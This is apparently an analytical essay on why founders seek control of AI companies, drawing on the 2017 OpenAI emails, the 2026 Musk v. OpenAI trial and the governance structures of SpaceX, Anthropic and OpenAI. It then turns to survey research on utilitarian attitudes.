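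The founders were less committed to openness than OpenAI's name suggested. In January 2016 Musk forwarded a warning that giving AI away could make the world more dangerous. Sutskever answered that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AGI came closer. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". The founders' hope of spreading AI's benefits seems more sincere than their commitment to open research, since they expressed that hope in private as well as in public.

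In February 2016, Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new researchers, and Musk told him to do whatever it took. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He did not explain where he had found this philosophy. In April, answering a journalist's question through his chief of staff, he wrote that they had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person".

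### Documents of 2017

The founders had to decide how that principle applied to them once they needed more money. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI might eventually take up to $10 billion of hardware. With the funding, he said, they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as perhaps "another reason to change course", and Brockman proposed that OpenAI move to a for-profit company in 2018 and later to a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step.

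Shivon Zilis, an adviser who acted as a go-between, sent Musk a summary of the other founders' concerns on 28 August. Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable condition, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he spent enough time on the company. They also asked whether the others could overrule him if they all disagreed with him. Musk answered within minutes that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

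The talks continued anyway. In texts on 4 September, Zilis and Brockman discussed Musk's wish to own between 50% and 60% of the equity, on which he had sounded "fairly non-negotiable". On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he, as the main investor, could appoint four directors, while Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16. With 16 members, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

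Musk wanted a rule that a new director could join the board only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so his four appointees could have rejected every new director and kept their majority indefinitely. Under the plan as he described it, he could have lost control only if directors he had appointed consented. Musk wrote that he was very tired and that the plan was approximate, and he may not have noticed this.

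He also had his wealth manager register a company for the purpose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. The company was a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated social purpose), which the founders called a "B-corp".

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the current structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiations had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared that he would keep his control as the company approached AGI, whatever he now intended. Musk had argued that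 they could always leave, but they replied that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual. They added that all of them feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

They also had doubts about Altman. They could not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. But they praised him for standing his ground on long-term control, and blamed themselves for having been ready to ignore it. The prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and because their equity seemed good enough, they had not worried about who would control AGI.

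This confession is unusually good evidence, because the two founders gained nothing by making it and thought they might lose both partners over it. The prospect of money had made them less interested in control, the opposite of what people commonly suspect of AI companies. What they wrote about Musk is weaker evidence, since they were interpreting another man's behaviour, but they wrote it years before anyone sued and while they still wanted to work with him.

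Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He did not answer the question about his motives in the collected emails, though the two had asked to meet and he may have answered in person. Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in them and had found their messages childish at times.

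### Brockman's journal and Musk's departure

Musk's lawyers quoted short pieces of Brockman's private journal in a court filing. OpenAI replied with longer extracts, which embarrass both sides, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). According to the filing, Musk insisted during a September 2017 call that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. But in Brockman's notes of the call, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also a B-corp or an ordinary company. He added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

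That remark shows that the founders knew how useful their ideals were, as does Brockman's statement to Musk in January 2018 that the moral high ground was "our biggest tool" and that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. Neither proves that the philanthropy was only a story, because people who sincerely believe in a cause also care about looking good, especially if they need to recruit idealistic researchers.

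What Brockman wrote about the nonprofit is more damaging. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" and that "the true answer is that we want him [Musk] out". He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He thought converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and he expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI says that nobody ever lied to Musk and that Musk's staff knew what the two men preferred, which may be true, though Brockman was less sure of it at the time.

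The same entry contains a rare 2017 mention of Mars. Zilis had asked how they would raise billions for a nonprofit. According to the notes, Musk was not going to risk his own money and was "not going to give up on mars". The next line is the question of why not, if he really thought AGI would come first and change everything. It is unclear whether these were Zilis's words or Brockman's. Either way, they concern what Musk would do with the fortune he already had, not why he wanted to control OpenAI.

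Musk's lawyers emphasized a 2017 entry by Brockman about money. Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026) quotes it as "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" KTVU's *Live updates* gives a different wording, dated August 2017, in which Brockman also called this the only chance to "get out from Elon". In both versions, Brockman was thinking about his own wealth while the founders were negotiating over OpenAI's future.

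By January 2018 Musk had decided that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI research at Tesla, suggested using Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow". Musk agreed that no other plan gave OpenAI a chance of rivaling Google. The others refused to join Tesla, and he left the board in February. In April Altman sent him a draft charter promising that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that was close to building AGI. Musk replied, "Sounds fine". In December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering without a dramatic change, but added, "I really hope I'm wrong."

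### Testimony in 2026

Musk took the stand first, on 28 April 2026, and told the jury that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. By his account, reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), the insult came at a meeting in 2015, where Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and Musk thought he was not taking the risks seriously.

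If Musk remembered this correctly, Page's utopian ideology helped start the contest for AI, and Musk was reacting against it. In his account, he was defending humanity against a successionist. But the account is his alone, given eleven years later in a case where he needed to show that he had founded OpenAI for unselfish reasons. The emails of 2015 and 2016 show that he and Altman were worried about Google, but they contain nothing about Page or the insult.

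Musk testified that he gave his money, time and name because OpenAI was to be a charity. He had donated about $38 million. He agreed that he had been open to a for-profit arm in 2017 and said it would break no promise "as long as the for-profit is in service to the non-profit". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports his explanation that the equity he had asked for should reflect his being the biggest backer at the time. He also said that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the talks over equity. He described SpaceX, his rocket company, as "life insurance for life as we know it", but this argument for settling other planets doesn't explain why he should own an AI company.

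According to Reuters, Brockman testified that Musk said he deserved a majority stake because of his business experience and meant to use it to build a self-sustaining city on Mars. "He said he needed $80 billion to create a city," Brockman told the jury, and "in the end, he needed full control". By Brockman's account, Musk would decide for himself when to give up that control. Brockman also described a meeting in August 2017 at which Musk rejected a proposed division of the equity, saying "I decline". Musk then walked towards him so fast that Brockman thought Musk was about to hit him, but Musk stormed out instead.

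Altman gave the jury other reasons for Musk's wish to control OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reports his testimony that Musk did not generally trust other people with important decisions and had made it a rule to join only ventures he controlled. Musk first proposed taking 90% of the equity for himself, a demand that Altman, quoted by DW, said "then softened, but it always was a majority". Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but, Bloomberg reports, would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen if he died, Musk said something like "I haven't thought about it a ton", and suggested that control might pass to his children. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment".

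Altman presented Musk's remark about his children as an answer made up on the spot, though it sounds dynastic. The lack of preparation is more revealing, because someone who wanted control of AGI to protect humanity over the long run would have a strong reason to plan for his own death. If Altman's memory is right, Musk had hardly considered what would happen after he died, despite having thought hard about being in charge.

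Other witnesses supported parts of this account. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). His testimony carries some weight because he was no ally of Altman's. In 2023 he wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", shortly before the board dismissed Altman for a few days. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, recalled that at the staff meeting where Musk announced he was leaving, Musk seemed to want to race to AGI because he was very worried that anyone else who got it "would do the wrong thing with it". When Achiam objected that a race would be reckless, Musk called him a jackass.

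Nearly all of these witnesses had something to gain. KTVU puts Achiam's stake in OpenAI at more than $50 million, and Brockman's was worth almost $30 billion. Altman said he had no direct stake. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, spent much of the cross-examination on former colleagues who had called Altman dishonest. Maxwell Zeff writes in WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* that Molo tried to show that Altman cared about power as much as Musk did. Altman admitted that around 2017 he had thought about running for governor of California, which suggests that the question in "Honest Thoughts" about his political goals was well informed.

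### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found for OpenAI after less than two hours. They decided only that Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year limit, and OpenAI had argued that he could not claim for any harm before August 2021 (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

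Jurors therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. They also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk said he would appeal because a precedent for looting charities would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving in America" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). He wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity (The Decoder, 2026).

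Neither side can cite this verdict as proof of anyone's ideology. The jury did not rule on the main claims, which concerned what the founders promised and where the money went. It could have decided those claims without considering whether Musk hoped to settle Mars or Altman hoped to build AGI.

### Weighing the motives

Fear of a rival is the best documented of Musk's possible motives. He expressed it privately in 2016, long before the lawsuit, and still did in 2018, when he had nothing to gain from OpenAI. Achiam, an opposing witness, also remembered it. This fear explains why Musk helped found OpenAI and wanted it to have billions of dollars, but not why he had to be in charge, since Sutskever and Brockman feared the same dictatorship and wanted to work with him to prevent it.

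In September 2017 they all agreed that Musk's control should be temporary, but they disagreed about whether anything should oblige him to give it up. Brockman and Sutskever wanted a guarantee, while Musk offered only a prediction that his control would "change quickly". If he had wanted power only until the danger passed, he could have accepted a guarantee, perhaps with an exception for emergencies. His refusal suggests that he either wanted to keep control or could not accept others deciding when it ended. He could reply that the guarantee might have taken effect at the worst moment, as the company neared AGI, and left the decisions to people he was beginning to distrust.

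Musk's dislike of being overruled fits these details best. It would explain his irritation at the idea that everyone else together might outvote him and his wish to hold a job he said he hated, both of which appear in documents from the time. Altman's testimony that Musk had a rule of joining only ventures he controlled also supports this explanation, as does OpenAI's statement that Musk said he had been "burned" by lacking control in the past. Musk's remark that he should probably lose if the whole board opposed him is evidence against it. But he may have found it easy to accept a defeat he did not expect, since he wrote in the same email that board votes are almost never close.

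The Mars motive has much weaker support. The claim that Musk wanted control of OpenAI to pay for a city on Mars comes entirely from his opponents in the case. OpenAI (2024) published it in December 2024, when Musk was already suing, and said he had made the remark on a phone call. The same post included long email threads but no document supporting this claim, and Musk's emails in the LessWrong collection never mention Mars. Musk does want a city on Mars, and SpaceX's board has since approved a share award that depends partly on a Martian colony of a million people, but that doesn't show he sought control of OpenAI to pay for one.

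Even if Brockman's memory is accurate, Mars explains Musk's demand for equity better than his demand for control. To get $80 billion, he needed shares worth that much. A 55% stake would have been enough once OpenAI was worth about $145 billion. By the time of the trial it was worth $852 billion, so less than 10% would have been enough. He needed control too only if he believed that the company would fail under anyone else or that the others would stop him from taking his money out. Altman's testimony also weakens the case for Mars as the decisive motive. If Musk insisted on controlling every venture he joined, he would have insisted on controlling OpenAI even without plans for Mars.

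If Mars did matter, it would be an odd example of a vision leading someone to seek control of AI, because Musk would have wanted AGI's profits for a city he could have imagined without AGI. The question in Brockman's journal is a good one. Someone who expected AGI to change everything within a few years had little reason to save his fortune for Mars, unless he saw the city as a refuge in case AGI went wrong.

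An ordinary desire for money is hard to separate from Musk's other motives. He was already very rich, and OpenAI itself says he told the founders that he did not care about equity personally. But he also expected a return in proportion to what he had put in, as most investors do. His later conduct looks more like competition. He started xAI as a for-profit company in 2023, sued OpenAI in 2024 and offered $97 billion for control of it in 2025. Under cross-examination he agreed that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI has the same problem. He still warned the court that AI might kill everyone, but he did not hold xAI to the standard he was asking the court to impose on OpenAI.

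The people who resisted Musk also had mixed motives. Brockman wanted to avoid an AGI dictatorship and wanted a billion dollars, and escaping Musk's control would help with both. His objection could still have been sincere, since in "Honest Thoughts" he and Sutskever had offered to give up equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if Musk would accept a safer structure. Altman's motives are harder to judge. He opposed Musk's control on principle in 2017, but he was also the only other candidate for chief executive, and he later got the job.

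## Who holds the votes at SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's founders fell out in 2017 over whether anything should oblige Musk to give up control. A company's legal documents settle such questions by fixing how many votes each owner has, who can dismiss the chief executive and when anyone's special powers end. SpaceX and Anthropic both had to publish these rules when they sold shares to the public in 2026. The rules are better evidence than an essay about the future, because they bind the founders and false statements about them can lead to lawsuits. But they show only which powers the founders kept, so readers have to infer why.

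### Votes without ownership

In an ordinary company each share carries one vote, so someone who owns a tenth of the shares casts a tenth of the votes. A dual-class company issues two kinds of share with different voting rights. If a founder keeps 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public owns 90 million with one vote each, the founder has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%, while owning a tenth of the company.

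The founder would lose that majority if the company sold another 20 million ordinary shares, which would reduce the founder's share of the votes to 48%. Founders' shares also usually become ordinary shares when they are sold or given away, so a founder who gave away 80% of them would have 17% of the votes even if the company sold no new shares.

Multi-class share structures have become common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, as did 41% of all companies that went public that year, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage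 points in their first three years, while single-class ones have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control makes companies more successful, because the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

### SpaceX

SpaceX absorbed Musk's xAI on 2 February 2026 and filed to go public on 20 May. According to the filing, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the company's mission is to make life multiplanetary, understand the true nature of the universe and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". SpaceX also argues in the filing that staying on one planet exposes humanity to threats it cannot predict or control, and adds, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs."

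Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the offering. According to investingLive (2026), he held 12.3% of the Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, left his post-offering share of the votes blank, when the offering's price and size were still undecided. The offering would have changed his share very little. The percentages above imply that Class B shares carried about 90% of all votes, so selling new Class A shares equal to 5% of the company would have lowered his share by less than one percentage point. Semafor also expected him to control 85% once the company was public.

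Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the board, so Musk could hold less than half of the total vote and still choose most of the directors, as long as he kept most of the Class B votes. Under a clause quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), overseers of investment funds pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself. They also objected that SpaceX, as a company with a controlling shareholder, does not need a majority of independent directors.

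Musk has far fewer votes at Tesla than at SpaceX. According to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026), he told investors on an earnings call that he wanted to own more of Tesla, but not to have so much control that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy". SpaceX's board cannot fire him. He may want more control there because he thinks the stakes are higher, although higher stakes also make a mad chief executive more dangerous. Or he may have asked for as much at Tesla as he thought its shareholders would grant.

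The board has also tied part of his pay to the mission. *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an award of one billion Class B shares that Musk will earn only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent Mars colony has at least a million inhabitants. The shares could then be worth $600 billion or more.

The award is weaker evidence of Musk's commitment to settling Mars than its size suggests. He already owned about five billion shares, worth roughly $700 billion at the expected valuation of $1.75 trillion. At a valuation of $7.5 trillion they would be worth about $3 trillion, whether or not anyone lived on Mars, and the award would add a fifth to that. He loses nothing if the colony never exists, and scientists quoted in the press doubt that he has a real plan for one. The board also chose shares with ten votes each, although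 cash or one-vote shares would have rewarded him just as well for settling Mars.

Roytburg takes the mission more seriously and argues that it explains the merger with xAI. Settlers would need robots to build their habitats, and the robots would need AI that runs on Mars, because signals from Earth arrive too late to steer them. On this reading, Musk wants AI in order to settle Mars. But the same article also gives a financial reason for the merger, since xAI was deep in debt and could not pay for its data centres alone. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while its satellite internet service made money. SpaceX also told investors that AI made up $26.5 trillion of its $28.5 trillion potential market, which makes AI sound like the main business rather than a tool for settlers.

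The merger also gave Musk no control over AI that he had lacked. SpaceX's filing describes it as a transaction between companies "under common control", since he already ran both. He had led SpaceX for two decades before he founded xAI, so he cannot have acquired his power there in order to control AI. The hope of settling Mars may well have motivated him to found SpaceX and keep control of it. But his control of a leading AI developer came through xAI, and he already had it when the merged company's mission statement was written.

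### Anthropic

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and announced on 20 November that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects.

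Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners hold most of the Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote on only a few matters. The other two classes have one share each, and their holders choose the entire board between them.

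One of the two belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-seat body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement for Anthropic, attributes it to the founders' commitment to social good and their belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. In October 2026 the trustees were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive who once worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell. The fifth seat was empty.

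The other single share belongs to a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), ordinary shareholders elected two of those directors before the listing, and outside investors elected the third. The change therefore gave the founders control of the outside investors' seat and took nothing from the trust.

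Nobody can dilute the founders' share, and it carries no right to profits. Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that the founders' ordinary shares together make up roughly a tenth of the company. If they all keep their pledge to give away 80% of that stake, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the votes. The donations will transfer wealth but not power, although Amodei has written that AI's leaders should be willing to give up both.

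One good reason to keep votes separate from wealth is that it lets Anthropic's founders give away their money without losing power. A founder with ordinary ten-vote shares loses power with every donation and so has a reason to keep the money. The arrangement also makes it less likely that Anthropic's founders want control mainly to get rich, since the share that gives them control pays them nothing directly, though control can still protect the value of what they own. It does not show whether they are motivated by concern for humanity or a liking for power, because a person with either motive would be glad to keep the votes after giving away the money.

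The founders' power has limits that Musk's lacks. No single founder controls the share, because any four of the seven decide how to vote it. If no four agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust chooses a majority of the board, and those directors could normally replace Amodei as chief executive against the founders' wishes.

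The trust has less power than its four seats suggest. Its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). According to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), one of the trust's four directors is "designated", and when the trust names this director or removes them without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees. The three directors chosen by the founders and one preferred by employees would make a majority of the seven-member board.

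Anthropic says it gives the founders so much power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, objects that public shareholders have to take this on faith because they can never outvote the seven founders. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan, observes that the arrangement is aimed at the common good and also shields Anthropic's leaders from the market. These two effects are hard to separate, because a leader who can ignore investors can either delay a dangerous product or rush it out.

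Other critics doubt that the trust would stop the founders. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque, and the agreement that governs it is not public. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who now choose their own successors. Frazier also found no explicit rule giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model.

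Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they like and can overrule the trust if employees support them. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trustees' careers support this view. They could probably recognize a dishonest executive, but might have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model was safe.

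### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the three companies whose board has dismissed its chief executive. The directors of the nonprofit that controlled the business could remove Altman without asking investors, and on 17 November 2023 they did, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

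Many commentators blamed effective altruism for Altman's dismissal. Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss him had ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of a prominent effective altruist charity. But the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so Toner and McCauley also needed the votes of Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Neither man was known as an effective altruist.

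More evidence for the directors' stated reason has since emerged. An independent review that OpenAI commissioned under its next board found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. At the 2026 trial Sutskever, whose memo had accused Altman of lying, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors (RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026)). If he did, the board did not invent its complaint about candour in November. Sutskever was in a position to know, and his testimony was unflattering because it showed that he had worked against a colleague for months.

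Effective altruism could still have affected how much the lying mattered to Toner and McCauley. Directors who believed that an evasive chief executive might soon control the most powerful technology in history would have much more reason to act than directors of an ordinary software company, who might tolerate him if he was making everyone rich. In that case the lack of candour was the reason for the dismissal, and their beliefs about AI made it seem urgent. Sutskever apparently shared those beliefs without belonging to the movement, which suggests that the expectation of AGI mattered more than effective altruism.

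The dismissal is also weak evidence that the directors wanted power for themselves. They already had it and used it to appoint another chief executive, and within days they agreed to a settlement under which most of them left the board. Someone determined to control AI for humanity's sake might have held out, even if most of the staff left. The directors may have feared, reasonably, that the staff would continue the work at Microsoft, where nobody would be bound by OpenAI's mission.

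In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the equity but can appoint and remove every director of the business. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

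Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks this protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit to hand out grants. She worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

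### Founders without the vision

Founders without a utopian mission also hold outsized voting power, so such a mission may not explain these votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta while owning less than 15% of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Both companies gave their founders these rights before going public, when Meta ran a social network and Google a search engine. The founders of Snap, best known for its disappearing-photo app, also have extra votes.

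Founder control is only weak evidence that a founder is driven by a great vision, on a rough estimate from Ritter's figures. Suppose that every founder with such a vision would insist on extra votes, and that 15 out of 31 other founders would get them anyway. Learning that a founder has extra votes would then about double the odds that a vision drives that founder, raising a one-in-five chance to about one in three. The evidence could be stronger for Musk, because many companies with two classes of shares give their founders far less than 85% of the votes. But an unusually large majority may only mean that investors were unusually eager to buy.

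Alphabet is an imperfect comparison because Page, if Musk's account of their 2015 quarrel is accurate, had a utopian vision of his own. But he had his votes long before that conversation, and Google didn't ask investors to accept them for the sake of posthuman life. Meta now pursues superintelligence as well, but Zuckerberg already had a majority of the votes and didn't need that goal to justify it.

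Some owners outside technology also keep control of a company to protect its mission. The Ochs-Sulzberger family elects most of the directors of The New York Times Company through a trust meant to keep the newspaper independent. Readers can believe this aim is sincere without thinking the family would make the best editors. The trust is a useful precedent for Anthropic because it shows that founders can want to stop investors from changing a company's purpose without hoping to transform humanity.

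### What a mission would require

If someone held control for the sake of a mission, the company's rules should let others remove them for abandoning it, and should keep protecting the mission after they die. A founder who mainly wanted to be in charge would care about such rules only as far as investors or regulators demanded them.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds decisive votes | Musk, with about 85% | Seven founders on general matters, and the trust for most directors | The foundation, for every director |
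| Who can dismiss the chief executive | Class B shareholders, which in practice means Musk | The board | The board |
| What ends the founders' special votes | Musk's losing his majority of Class B votes | Fewer than three founders staying in the holding company for 90 days | No founder elects directors by special votes |
| What happens if the leader abandons the mission | He forgoes the Mars award but keeps his votes | The trust can replace its directors, but the founders keep their votes | The foundation can replace the board |

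SpaceX does worst on this test because Musk keeps his votes whether or not the company pursues Mars, although his bonus depends on it. SpaceX could have given him ten votes a share only while it spent a set fraction of its income on settling Mars, or let independent directors remove him if he gave up on it. A colony of a million people may also take longer than his lifetime to build, so rules designed around that goal would deal with his successors at least as much as with him. The existing rules would suit a founder who had lost interest in Mars as well as they suit one who wants to settle it and trusts nobody else to do so.

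Anthropic's structure does better, because outsiders choose most of the board and the founders' share eventually expires. It is less clear why the founders needed 50.1% of the other votes when the trust already existed to protect the mission. Giving those votes to the trust too would have shown that they did not insist on being the stewards themselves. They could fairly reply that trustees with both powers would answer to nobody, and that two groups who can obstruct each other are safer than one. That is a reason to have a second group, but it could be elected by employees or chosen by a public authority instead of consisting of these seven people.

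How the founders use their votes will be better evidence of their motives than how they got those votes. The usual case for shielding an AI company from investors is that the company may need to lose money for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow the development of its most advanced AI unless the rest of the industry does the same. He also says the company expects to fall behind its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. If so, the founders have kept the power to give up profit for safety while telling investors not to expect it. Their reason may be a sincere fear of less careful rivals or just a desire to win.

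On paper, OpenAI comes closest to what a mission would require, because no founder has shares that can block the foundation. But in 2023 a board with similar authority dismissed Altman and could not keep him out. He had no special votes to protect him, but he had the support of a very large investor and the loyalty of employees, many of whom stood to make a great deal of money under him. The foundation's directors now have clearer legal powers, but to remove Altman they would still need enough employees to stay and work for someone else.

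## Surveys and experiments on people who hold these views

Surveys can compare hundreds of people who hold a belief with people who do not, and experiments can present an idea to some people and not others. A company's voting rules don't allow such comparisons, because they reflect the choices of a few founders, and nobody can find out how those founders would have acted without their visions. Researchers have studied utilitarians, people who approve of uploading minds, people asked to imagine a utopia, and technology entrepreneurs. None of these studies measured willingness to seize control of AI, but several tested a step in the argument that utopian beliefs lead to it.

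### Concern for everyone and willingness to harm

Torres fears believers who combine a vision of paradise with the view that the end justifies the means. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) showed that these attitudes are separate by dividing utilitarian thinking into two parts. "Impartial beneficence" is equal concern for everyone's well-being, even at great cost to oneself. "Instrumental harm" is willingness to hurt innocent people when this would help a greater number.

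The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers began with 94 statements, asked 11 moral philosophers to criticize them, and tested the remaining 77 on 960 people recruited online. Five statements in the final scale measure impartial beneficence, for example that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four, which measure instrumental harm, concern harming one innocent person to help several others, torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb, accepting innocent deaths as collateral damage, and briefly using political oppression if nothing else could secure the people's happiness.

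Only instrumental harm is directly relevant to seizing power, because a coup requires overriding people who object and probably hurting some of them. Someone who cares equally about everybody has a reason to want a good future, but could work for it under another person's leadership. The scale is of little use for studying milder forms of control, since a founder who only wants a majority of a company's votes need not hurt anyone.

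The statement about oppression is the closest to the case of AI. But it assumes that oppression is the only way and that it will soon end, and people would dispute both points in a real case. Sutskever and Brockman, for example, did not believe in 2017 that Musk's control of OpenAI would be temporary. Someone could agree with the statement and never meet a situation that satisfied its conditions.

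In a second sample of 282 people, the two attitudes were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 54% of people in the upper half on one attitude would be in the upper half on the other, compared with 50% by chance. The two attitudes also went with different traits:

| Correlation with | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
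|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 (may be chance) | 0.30 |
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identifying with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Share of a $100 bonus they would give to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 (may be chance) |
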